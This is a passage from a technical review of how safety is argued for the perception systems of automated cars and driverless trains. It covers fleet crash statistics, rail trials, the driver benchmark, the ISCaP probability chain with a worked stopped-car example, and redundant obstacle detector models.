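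Even a very low pedestrian crash rate is little evidence of how well a car's perception module works, because the rate also depends on the car's other safeguards. Suppose car A's detector misses a pedestrian in one dangerous encounter in 100, and its other safeguards, such as low speed and a second sensor, fail in one such miss in 1,000. Car A then hits a pedestrian in one encounter in 100,000. Car B has the same collision rate if its detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and its safeguards fail in one miss in 100. Suppose the operator then lets both cars drive faster, and the safeguards fail in one miss in 10. Car A will now hit a pedestrian in one encounter in 1,000 and car B in one in 10,000, a difference that no one could have predicted from their earlier crash rates.

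Waymo combines the crashes of all its software versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes for a firm comparison, but the combined total can hide a serious fault in one version. If an update caused one additional serious crash every 20 million miles, Waymo's rate of serious crashes would be multiplied by about five or six but would still be around 70% below the human rate. Faults that have not yet hurt anyone do not appear in injury figures at all. One example is the defect behind Waymo's school bus recall, from which the company reported no collisions.

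Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the results carry over from one software version to the next. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an earlier comparison, after 7.1 million miles, that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. The figure after 271.3 million miles is 82%, and almost four fifths of those miles came after the peer-reviewed study of 2025. A company whose updates often made its cars much more dangerous would be unlikely to show such a steady result. This is stronger evidence for the company's process for releasing software than for the safety of any particular release.

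One reply is that overall outcomes are what matter, because an injured person gains nothing from a good detection score and a fleet total includes interactions between components that nobody thought to test. Waymo similarly argues that cars unable to handle difficult situations would not have such low crash rates. This is a strong argument for a city deciding whether the existing service has reduced injuries, and component tests could not replace the fleet record for that purpose. It is weaker for an engineer deciding whether to install a retrained detector tomorrow, since the new detector has no fleet record yet. Waymo says that its crash comparison does not establish whether the system is "safe enough", and it bases each release on a separate safety case.

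### AutomatedTrain and other rail trials

On open railways, unlike on metros and remote mining lines, the published evidence on driverless trains comes from short trials.

Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company and eight partners ran the AutomatedTrain project from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42 million of German federal funding. They wanted a train to travel without a driver from its siding to its first platform, and later back. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a trade fair handbook from the German rail digitalisation programme, describes how a converted Siemens Mireo regional train did this at Siemens' test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath.

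The Mireo train started up, ran a self-check and reported to the operations centre whether it was ready. On command, it drove to the platform at up to 40 km/h while the perception module monitored the track ahead. The software compared detected objects with a digital map to avoid mistaking fixed railway equipment for an obstacle. An automatic processing module then determined whether to sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre. The partners presented the project in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026.

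Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* concludes that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. According to Siemens, a safety-related platform called AVVO monitors the train's movement and brings it to a safe state after any malfunction. The platform can react only to malfunctions it recognises, so it has none to react to if the detector overlooks a person while all its parts are working.

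The low speed also made the detector's task easier because the train needed less distance to stop. A passenger train needs about 86 m to stop from 40 km/h, compared with 916 m from 160 km/h, assuming the brake delay and deceleration in the European Railway Agency's worked example. The demonstration therefore provides evidence about movements between sidings and platforms, but very little about running at line speed.

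The project also tested perception in ordinary traffic on another train, a class 430 Stuttgart S-Bahn. This train carried an object detection system from Bosch in shadow mode, where the system analysed the track without controlling the train. The Stuttgart runs can therefore show what Bosch's system detects on a busy network, but not how the train would have behaved if it had braked for each detection. The Mireo, which had almost identical hardware but different software, did act on its detections, but at a closed test centre. Neither train was used to test a complete system acting on its own perception in public traffic.

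The project followed the first five phases of EN 50126, the European railway standard for reliability and safety, which run from the first concept to the division of requirements among subsystems. The assessor TÜV Süd examined its work. Before anyone can authorise such a train for service, a manufacturer must still design a product, validate it and have it accepted. The partners have specified but not built a safe on-board computer powerful enough for object detection, and they have tried out fault diagnosis for the sensors only in the laboratory. Siemens describes the project as groundwork for standardisation and subsequent approval. Its statement does not include the number of runs, missed obstacles or false alarms.

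Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes a Dutch trial on the open railway, in which a converted commuter train made 49 autonomous GoA4 runs between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The line is double-track, with a speed limit of 125 km/h. Stereo cameras and lidar detected signals and obstacles, a collision avoidance system combined their output with train protection and train control, and operators in Utrecht could take over remotely. The trial tested the interfaces between perception, protection and remote driving together on a working line, but it had too few runs to give a useful failure rate, and most runs may not have met an obstacle. Even if all 49 had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence.

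Shunting yards are another place to gain experience at low speed. Between 2020 and 2022, the Dutch infrastructure manager ProRail, the freight operator Lineas and the manufacturer Alstom used several cameras and a radar to automate a freight locomotive. ProRail (2023) reports that the locomotive detected people, cars and wagons in fog and stopped for them. A driver was always on board to intervene, so the trial did not have to show that the system could work without one.

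### The train driver as a benchmark

If trials cannot yet produce a failure rate, a developer may instead try to show that the system is at least as good as the driver it replaces, though engineers disagree on how good drivers are. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) notes that EU rules allow this simplified approach where the new system has similar functions and interfaces to the old one. *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022) derives the requirement to at least match the driver from the EU's objective of preserving the existing level of railway safety.

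*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) contrasts two estimates of human drivers' performance. The first simply assumes one human error per 1,000 hours (10⁻³ per hour), which would set a comparatively demanding target for a perception system. The second is a finding that drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility. The original study, *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024), gives about 28% in good visibility and about 12% across all conditions.

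Lahneche and colleagues used accident data from a major European railway operator to estimate how often obstacles appear. The data include collisions but not the cases where a driver stopped in time, so they undercount obstacles. The team therefore looked at accidents at night and in curves, where a driver cannot see an obstacle soon enough to stop. If no driver can avoid a collision in these conditions, the collision rate equals the rate at which obstacles appear.

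In simplified form, let r₀ be the number of collisions per kilometre travelled in poor visibility and r₁ the number per kilometre in good visibility. Drivers then avoid a share p = 1 − r₁/r₀ of collisions in good visibility. A result of 28% means that for every 100 collisions in poor visibility, there are 72 in good visibility over the same distance.

This calculation works only if obstacles are equally common in both conditions. If there are 50% more obstacles by day, when more people and vehicles are about, the same accident figures would mean that drivers avoid 52% of collisions in good visibility. If obstacles are more common at night, drivers avoid fewer than 28%. The estimate also rises if drivers avoid some collisions in the dark, for example from 28% to 35% if they avoid 10% there. Four of the six authors work at Futurail, a Munich company that develops driverless train technology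 and would find a low benchmark easier to meet. This is a reason to repeat the analysis with other data, though it isn't evidence of an error.

The two figures in the dispute also measure different things. The 10⁻³ per hour is a rate of errors over time, while the 28% is the share of encounters in which the driver avoids a collision. Converting one into the other requires the number of obstacles per hour. If a driver meets an obstacle every 720 hours on average and hits 72% of them, there is one collision every 1,000 hours. The figures would then agree numerically, but most of those collisions might involve no human error, only an obstacle that came into view too late.

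In 2020, Rosić and colleagues surveyed 68 train drivers from three Serbian operators about collisions and near misses in their careers. The drivers had an average of 21.7 years' experience.

| Obstacle | Collisions | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 53 | 255 |
| Vehicle at a level crossing | 69 | 217 |
| Object that endangers the train | 27 | 54 |
| Large animal | 18 | 37 |
| Another train | 7 | 6 |

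The survey is better evidence of what drivers encounter than of how well they perform. Near misses make up about three quarters of these events, which looks much better than 28%, but a person who steps off the track in time counts as a near miss even if the driver did nothing. The collisions with people also include suicides, which a driver can rarely prevent. Many of the figures come from memory, since most drivers gave exact numbers only for collisions with trains, landslides and people.

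Rosić and colleagues took their frequencies mainly from Danish safety reports. In 2019 Denmark recorded 13 serious and 186 minor accidents involving obstacles, and more than 1,200 other dangerous events with people or at level crossings, most of them near misses. Accident statistics therefore leave out most of the encounters that an obstacle detection system would have to handle.

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter knows when an obstacle is present. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* provides a public dataset of 711 measurements of driver performance from such experiments. Drivers in an experiment may be more alert than after hours on a quiet line, so these results could set a higher benchmark than everyday driving would. A German working group is preparing a specification, DIN SPEC 91516, on human performance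 as a basis for specifying AI in automatic train operation.

A single average would be a poor requirement for a detector, whatever number engineers choose. A train with good night vision could match a driver's overall 12% while missing people in daylight whom a driver would have seen. Comparing the train and the driver separately for each kind of obstacle, distance and visibility would reveal this weakness, and would also exclude the collisions that neither could have prevented.

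### What drivers know and engineers have to specify

The Serbian drivers also said that they judge an obstacle by its distance, its movement and its position relative to the space the train needs, and that with people they consider body language too. For a railway worker on the track, a driver will usually only sound the horn, because the worker is trained and can be expected to step aside. For a small child, the driver will start braking even at a great distance. Train drivers worry less about a car that is just leaving a level crossing than about one approaching it at speed, although only the first is on the track.

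The processing module could not reproduce this behaviour from an output that contains only the class "person" and a position. Braking for everybody would avoid the need for finer distinctions, and railways traditionally treat uncertain cases as the worst case. Rosić and colleagues argue that this principle has limits here because emergency braking carries its own risks and a train without staff takes much longer to restart after a stop. They propose introducing AI-based detection first on driverless trains that still have staff aboard, and using that experience to improve it.

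Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 people at five companies about how the car industry writes requirements for perception systems. The interviewees found it difficult to write requirements in advance and often worked from driving scenarios and descriptions of the operational design domain (ODD) instead. They also had trouble specifying rare situations, detecting when a car leaves its ODD, quantifying quality, and breaking down requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for its components.

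Part of a perception module's specification is in its training data, which often comes from other companies. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews in the Swedish car industry about why carmakers and suppliers struggle to agree on what data and labels they need. The interviews showed that the industry lacked effective measures of data quality and clear definitions of a good label, and that working methods and business relationships added to the confusion.

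If the contract does not specify, for example, whether a woman pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist, two labelling teams may label her differently, and a network trained on both sets of labels may switch between the classes from frame to frame. The supplier would still have met the contract. The carmaker might notice the problem only when the output reaches a tracker or path predictor that relies on a stable class, as Uber's did in Tempe.

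Interviews like these can identify where specifications are inadequate, but 19 people are too few to show how often the problem leads to a dangerous car. Thomas and Conrad describe the same problem for trains, where most requirements on perception exist only implicitly, in the data that developers use to train and test the network. They recommend dividing the ODD into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own required behaviour, training examples and tests. One micro-ODD could be a child beside the track in low sun. An engineer could then check whether the data cover that case and how the detector performs in it, but only if somebody has thought to list it.

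## Deriving detector requirements from vehicle hazards

Safety targets for a whole vehicle count crashes, while tests of a detector count the frames it gets wrong. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with two sample claims from an earlier safety case template: an automated vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no step that leads from the second figure to the first. The remaining 13% could mean that the detector briefly misses every light, which a tracker can fill in, or that it never detects about one light in eight.

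### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers derive a detector's requirements from the hazards the whole vehicle poses. In a hazard analysis, they go through the driving situations the vehicle may encounter, identify what it could do wrong in each, and set safety goals. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazard is injury to vulnerable road users, the hazardous event is a collision with this pedestrian, and the safety goal is to prevent such collisions.

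Developers can meet the goal in more than one way, since it sets no requirement for the detector itself. With a delay of 1 s and a deceleration of 5.76 m/s², a car needs about 31 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 14 m from 30 km/h. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles therefore more than halves the distance at which the detector has to find the pedestrian.

Once the developers have chosen the speed, they can write the perception requirement. Czarnecki and Salay divide it into two parts. The first defines what the module must report, which for a pedestrian may include position, posture, movement and activity. It also lists conditions that could make the task harder, such as poor light, unusual clothing or a partly hidden body. The second sets the detection range, the permitted uncertainty and the time limit for each driving situation. Czarnecki and Salay also suggest recording how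 often human labellers disagree, because frequent disagreement can reveal an unclear definition before anyone trains a network on it.

Salay and colleagues cite an example in which a vehicle must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and the analysts conclude that the detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. Salay and colleagues find the example convincing but object that it offers no general method for deriving the detector requirement from the vehicle requirement. It is also unclear how often the detector's location error may exceed 50 cm.

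### Which objects the module needs to perceive

A requirement must also specify which objects count. Public test datasets usually use simple rules for this. KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe, counts only objects taller than a minimum height in the image, and nuScenes, another driving dataset, sets a distance limit for each object class. Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, criticise such limits as arbitrary and derive relevance from the driving task instead, calling an object relevant if it can change the set of trajectories open to the car.

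Mori and colleagues test relevance using minimum rules from German traffic law that any planner must follow, because results from testing with one particular planner would hold only for that planner. For example, a car must be able to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes suddenly, and it must not impede others unnecessarily. The second rule makes some vehicles behind the car relevant too.

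Wherever something is unknown, the method assumes the worst. When a car follows another vehicle, the car is assumed to accelerate as hard as the tyres allow during its reaction time t and then brake at a guaranteed rate a_b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at the physical limit a_max. Leaving aside the sizes of the vehicles, the vehicle ahead is relevant if the gap is smaller than

d = v₁t + ½a_max t² + (v₁ + a_max t)²/(2a_b) − v₂²/(2a_max),

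where v₁ is the car's speed and v₂ that of the vehicle ahead. Mori and colleagues set t at 1.5 s, a_max at 10 m/s² and a_b at 7 m/s². If both vehicles travel at 130 km/h, d is about 187 m. If the vehicle ahead is almost stationary, d rises to about 252 m.

Mori and colleagues applied their criteria to drone recordings of German motorways with 348,000 labelled vehicle positions. Relevant vehicles were up to about 250 m away when the car was following them, and up to 400 m away in other situations. The recorded stretches of road were only about 420 m long, so greater distances could hardly have appeared in the data. The sensors used for Cirrus, a dataset made specifically for motorway driving, reach 250 m.

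Much of this distance comes from the assumption about acceleration. A car that accelerates at 10 m/s² for 1.5 s is 54 km/h faster by the time it brakes, which almost no road car can manage at motorway speed. If the car holds its speed during the reaction time, the two distances in the example fall from 187 m to 82 m and from 252 m to 147 m. Mori and colleagues accept counting some irrelevant objects because this only makes the perception test stricter. That is reasonable for choosing test objects, but a developer who used the same distances to buy sensors might pay for range the car rarely needs. The assumed braking rate of 7 m/s² is achievable on wet roads but not on ice, so it is not a worst case.

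Storms, Mori and Peters (2023), in *SURE-Val*, extended the criteria to city streets and proposed a way to check them. They removed the objects classed as irrelevant from the input of a component that predicts how human drivers will move. If the objects are irrelevant, the predictions should be as good as before. Results on a large dataset supported the criteria. However, an object that matters only in rare cases can go unnoticed in an overall comparison, and a human driver may have ignored an object that a safe car should have noticed.

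Knowing that an object is relevant does not tell engineers how accurately the module must perceive it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares two detections of the same truck, one that places it too far away and one that places it too close. It treats the first as more dangerous because the car may brake too late, whereas the second may only cause needless braking.

### The ISCaP template

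Salay and colleagues propose a template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), that connects crashes to single frames through a chain of probabilities. Its central concept is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. One pattern pairs a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic with sequences in which the detector misses or misplaces an approaching car for long enough that the planner starts the turn.

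The top claim limits the probability that a randomly chosen frame of driving contains a crash caused by misperception. It assumes that all other components work as designed. The template breaks this limit down in four steps.

1. **Divide the crashes by hazard.** Each hazardous misperception pattern receives its own limit, and a residual limit covers crashes that the analysts have not listed. The patterns must not overlap, so that the limits can simply be added up: γ_total ≥ γ_residual + γ₁ + γ₂ + … Developers can treat the total as a budget and allow more risk for one hazard if they reduce it for another.

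2. **Split each limit into three factors.** For one pattern,

   P(crash) = P(crash | situation and misperceptions) × P(misperceptions | situation) × P(situation).

The factors are the probability of a crash once the pattern has occurred, the misperception rate, and the exposure (how often the driving situation arises). A separate claim is that no other sequence of misperceptions can cause a crash in this situation.

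3. **Divide the misperception rate by perception conditions.** These are conditions such as rain, darkness or crowding that affect the detector without changing what the car has to do. The overall rate is the sum over all conditions of the rate in each condition times the share of situations in which it occurs.

4. **Relate sequences to single frames.** A formula, which Salay and colleagues call a linking expression, converts the error rate per frame into the probability of a dangerous sequence. Testers can then measure the error rate on recorded frames and add a margin for the limited size of the sample.

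Developers need a different kind of evidence for each number. Simulation can estimate how often a sequence of misses ends in a crash, weather records can show how often it rains, and sales statistics can show how common cars of a certain colour are. Only the error rates per frame come from tests of the detector. When developers retrain the detector, they have to repeat those tests, but most of the structure above them can stay the same. Developers have to address whether the test data are suitable in a separate argument about the component, for which they can use a method such as AMLAS.

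The factors also help developers decide where to improve the detector first. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* derives such a ranking from its own model, with fast driving on the open road first and slow driving on the open road last. A developer might use a separate perception channel for each situation, because a single network is harder to improve for one situation alone.

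The residual is the hardest part to estimate. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from NHTSA's published list of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States, and basing the residual on the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers. The dragging in San Francisco is a reason to doubt that assumption, because it began after a collision and a list of situations that lead to crashes could easily omit it.

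### Worked example: a stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in detail. An automated car travels at up to 40 km/h in a small city, in daylight and clear summer weather, and approaches a stopped car. Its detector, PointPillars, processes ten lidar point clouds per second. The planner begins braking about 35 m away at a comfortable 2.01 m/s², which would stop the automated car 4 m behind the stopped car. The brakes can deliver at most 2.86 m/s².

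If the detector misses the stopped car, the tracker keeps it in memory and the planner continues to brake. After nine misses in a row, the tracker drops it, and the planner may release the brakes or even accelerate. Using equations of motion and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that this is most dangerous when the vehicle is 19.65 m from the stopped car. If the planner accelerates at full power for 0.48 s from that point, even maximum braking cannot prevent a collision.

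At ten frames per second, 0.48 s is five frames after rounding up. Together with the nine misses that the tracker bridges, the detector must therefore miss the stopped car at least 14 times. Braking comfortably from 40 km/h takes about 5.5 s, so there are at most 55 frames in which these misses can occur. If every frame has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least 14 misses:

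P = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55.

The team estimated p by testing PointPillars on KITTI frames with a car directly ahead. They treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 m as crowded and calculated a 99% confidence interval for each miss rate.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
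| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to a misperception rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. To estimate exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and 500 m between intersections. The car covers 1.11 m per frame, so about 0.0022 of all frames mark the end of such an approach. They also assume that every sequence with 14 misses causes a crash, which gives 1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

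An hour of driving has 36,000 frames, so the bound corresponds to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. At a steady 40 km/h, this is about 320 crashes per million miles. This hazard alone would exceed three times the sample target of 89 for all crashes.

The figure is an upper bound for one hazard and does not predict how often this car would crash. A real car will not meet a stopped car at every intersection or always approach at the speed limit. Fourteen misses may also be harmless if they are spread out, because the tracker can bridge each short gap. The formula gives a misperception rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 170 times lower, when the measured miss rates replace the upper bounds.

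The size of the test sample has a large effect on the result. Salay and colleagues expected a higher miss rate in crowded scenes but measured a slightly lower one. Crowded scenes still account for 89% of the misperception rate, because the team had only 67 such frames, with three misses, and had to add a large margin. If 1,479 crowded frames had shown the same 4.5% miss rate, the overall misperception bound would have been about one-ninth as large.

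The margin for crowded scenes is also too small, although the published result is conservative about the driving situation. Salay and colleagues calculated the margin with a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level has an upper bound of about 15% rather than 11%, which raises the misperception rate from about 10⁻⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻³.

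### Misses that persist from frame to frame

The binomial formula also treats misses as independent. Salay and colleagues consider this reasonable for errors caused by rain, which can disturb each position measurement separately, but not for a car whose surface reflects the laser badly in every frame.

Suppose, at the other extreme, that the detector misses a given car either in every frame or in none. The probability of a dangerous sequence is then the miss rate per frame. With the upper bounds from the example, this is 0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110, or about 0.07, which is 700 times the published value. The average error rate in the detector test would be the same in both cases.

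| Assumption about misses | Dangerous sequences per approach | Upper bound on crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| Independent, but one car in 10,000 always missed | 0.0002 | 0.016 |
| Independent, but one car in 1,000 always missed | 0.0011 | 0.09 |
| Each car missed in every frame or in none | 0.07 | 5.5 |

The last row is a theoretical limit, because no developer would put a car on the road that might crash every eleven minutes. The second and third rows are more realistic. If the detector always misses one car in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual trailer or a very dark finish, the risk doubles. The test had 1,546 frames, so it probably would not have included such a car. Even if it had, one extra miss would barely have changed the average.

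Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They consider it reasonable to assume independence for "typical" cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars. To use them, developers would need to know how common unusual cars are and which features make a car unusual for this detector. Traffic data could give them an estimate of the frequency, but they may discover the features only after the detector has failed.

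*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how the same assumption can mislead a tracker. In one KITTI recording, a lidar detector follows a distant car for some time, loses it for three frames and then finds it again. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the car's distance and its black surfaces, which absorb laser light, caused the gap.

In the example, the tracker assigns a 99.9% probability to the car's existence before the gap. If it treats misses as independent, each with a 5% probability, that estimate falls to 11% after three misses, because three independent misses of a real car are so unlikely that it is more likely there was never a car. If the tracker allows for a car becoming temporarily undetectable, the estimate stays at 87.5%.

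Motro and Ghosh tested this change on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles, using a standard tracking score that counts missed objects, false objects and confused identities. The score rose from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple lidar detector, from 45.7 to 46.5 with a combination of camera and sparse lidar, and only from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong lidar detector. They suggest that the strong detector may have produced few unexpected misses, partly because their tracker already accounted for hidden objects. These small gains do not show how long misses typically last, which a safety calculation would need.

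*TRIM*, a preliminary study from October 2026, also found that its monitor worked better with a sequence of frames than with a single frame. The monitor uses a lidar detector's internal activity to predict when the detector is missing an object.

A developer could avoid the independence assumption by counting complete approaches instead of frames. Testers would drive past many different stopped cars and record the longest run of misses for each, which would reveal persistent misses directly. However, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in 10,000 contains a dangerous run of misses, they would need about 30,000 approaches without one. The frame-based method needs far less data because it assumes, without testing, that misses in different frames are independent.

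### How a different tracker changes the requirement

Nine of the 14 misses in the threshold come from the tracker's memory, so the threshold is not a property of the detector. Suppose the developers shorten this memory so that the tracker drops an object after four misses. They might have a good reason, because a long memory also retains false objects. Motro and Ghosh describe a lidar detector that mistook a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles for a vehicle over several frames. Retaining such an object for longer may cause needless braking.

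With the shorter memory, nine misses are enough for a crash. For the same detector and test results, the bound on dangerous sequences rises more than 160-fold, from about 0.0001 to 0.016. Crowded scenes contributed 89% of the original bound but contribute only 38% of the new one, so a team collecting crowded training scenes would be working on the smaller part of the problem.

Changing the tracker tightens the requirement on the detector. If the miss rate is the same in all scenes, keeping the probability of a dangerous sequence at 0.0001 allows the detector to miss the car in about 8% of frames with the original tracker, but only about 3.4% with the new one. The same detector, missing the car in 5% of frames, would therefore meet the requirement with the original tracker and fail it with the new one.

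The time the tracker needs to recognise an object again also matters. The example assumes that braking resumes with the first new detection. If the tracker waits for three matching detections, braking remains off for two more frames, and 12 misses can be enough. The bound then rises almost ninefold, to about 0.0009. A requirement on the miss rate is therefore valid only for a particular tracker and its settings, and developers have to recalculate it if they change either.

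Another team's reuse of the stopped-car example shows how easily an analysis can omit the link between frames and sequences. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied ISCaP to YOLOv5, a camera-based detector. They grouped road images by weather, type of scene, time of day and image quality, and excluded two of the ten groups because the detector was unreliable in them. For the remaining groups, they calculated a misperception rate of 0.23 and, with the same exposure as before, a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, which is equivalent to about 18 crashes per hour.

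Salvi and colleagues describe the same tracker and the same 9 + 5 misses, but their calculation appears to use the miss rate for single frames without converting it to a rate for sequences. At such a high miss rate, this simplification would understate the risk, even though 14 misses are normally much rarer than one. With a 23% chance of a miss in each of 55 frames, the detector would miss the car about 13 times on average, and the probability of at least 14 misses would be about 0.4, compared with 0.23 for a miss in a single frame.

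### Late outputs and risk ratings by judgement

ISCaP needs test data for every hazard, which developers rarely have at the start of a project. A conventional risk assessment uses ratings instead. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combine two such methods from the car industry and apply them to camera-based perception in vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4.

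Analysts use the first method to identify hazards that arise without an attacker. They rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could still control it, and derive an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from the three ratings. They use the second method to identify possible attacks and rate their impact and feasibility. Pavlitska and colleagues apply both methods to five known limitations of neural networks.

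| Limitation | Example of a hazard | Risk from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | Network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | High |
| Low efficiency | Output arrives too late to brake or steer | Medium or low |
| Poor explainability | Developers cannot find hidden failure modes | Medium |
| Implausible outputs | False obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | Medium |
| Poor robustness | Manipulated object causes a misclassification | High |

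Analyzing late outputs as a hazard and as an attack can lead to different conclusions. Large networks need a lot of computing power, so a car's computer may not always deliver their results in time. Pavlitska and colleagues give this hazard the worst rating for controllability, because a driver could not take over soon enough. They rate it much lower as an attack. They consider it a medium risk that an attacker slows the network with flickering lights or other rapid changes in the scene, and a low risk that an attacker delays transmission to the planner. Developers may accept the low risk if they monitor it. A developer who read only the attack ratings could easily give late outputs too little attention.

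The safety goal for this hazard is to deliver perception information "within safety-critical deadlines", but the assessment sets none. A calculation like the one for the stopped car can help set them. In that example, the car can go without braking for less than 0.48 s at the worst moment. If the tracker has already lost the stopped car and the first new detection arrives 0.2 s late, braking stays off for two more frames, the same delay as when the tracker waits for three matching detections. The deadline would need to be shorter at a higher speed or with weaker brakes.

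Pavlitska and colleagues assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts, and name this as the main limitation of their analysis. Other analysts might rate the same hazards differently. These risk levels can help a team choose which hazards to examine first, but the team cannot use a "medium" risk in a budget of crashes per hour until somebody has measured how often the output is late and how often the car needs it at those times.

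## Probability models of redundant obstacle detection

Several mediocre detectors can together meet a demanding safety target if they rarely miss the same obstacle. Probability models calculate how much this redundancy helps. The results depend on the target, each detector's miss rate and how independent the detectors' failures are. Independence is the hardest of the three to establish.

### Targets per hour and per demand

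Under European rules, railway engineers can set a safety target by following an accepted code of practice, adopting the performance of a similar system, or estimating the risk explicitly. According to Thomas and Conrad, no code of practice yet covers safety-critical machine learning, and driverless metros are a poor reference because they run on protected tracks. Engineers also disagree about whether to use the train driver as a benchmark. Explicit estimation starts from the severity and frequency of dangerous events. Thomas and Conrad report that Braband and colleagues used this method in 2023 to give individual driving functions targets ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The safe.trAIn project extended this work and arrived at its target of a 1% probability of failure on demand.

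Railway standards tie each SIL to a rate. SIL 1 corresponds to a tolerable rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 3 to one between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The number of obstacles per hour links the 1% target to these rates. If a train meets d obstacles per hour and the detector misses a share q of them, the rate of undetected obstacles is

h = d × q.

| How often the train meets an obstacle | Undetected obstacles per hour if the detector misses 1% | Miss probability needed for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
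|---|---|---|
| Twice a day | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² |

If a train meets two obstacles a day, a detector that just meets the 1% target misses one every 1,200 hours, a rate more than 8,000 times the upper limit for SIL 3. The 1% target matches the SIL 3 limit only if the train meets one obstacle in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running.

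An operator can meet a target per hour by fencing the line, without improving the detector. A target per demand does not depend on how many obstacles the line has, so a train moved to a line with ten times as many would still meet the target, but its detector would miss ten times as many obstacles.

The amount of testing required differs just as much. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of obstacles, testers need 299 independent encounters without a miss. For the 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ in the first row of the table, they would need about 2.5 million. Redundancy is attractive because each detector then has to meet only a modest target.

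### Six camera channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, model a redundant system for GoA4 freight trains on open lines and define the hazard as a report of "no obstacle" when one is present. They set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, because a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. They also cite the German research project ATO-RISK, which regarded SIL 3 as the strictest level that obstacle detection would need.

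The basic unit is a module of two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. They exchange no data. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and if the channels estimate different distances, it passes on the shorter one. If they keep disagreeing, the voter also signals a fault.

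A fault tree starts from the hazard and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In this one, the hazard can occur if the channels contradict each other and the voter mishandles the contradiction, or if both channels fail at once. Both fail at once if both cameras deliver unusable images and neither detects the problem, or if both classifiers miss the obstacle. The researchers require SIL 4 development for all hardware and software, so they leave ordinary design faults out of the calculation and include only random hardware faults and classification errors.

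The researchers then describe the module as a Markov chain, a model that moves between states at fixed rates. In each cycle, both channels record an image, classify it and transmit the result, and the voter decides. Any of these steps can go wrong. A probabilistic model checker, a program that explores all possible paths through the model, adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in an unreported obstacle. In the parametric version, the miss probabilities of the two classifiers remain symbols, so the result is a formula into which engineers can later insert measured values.

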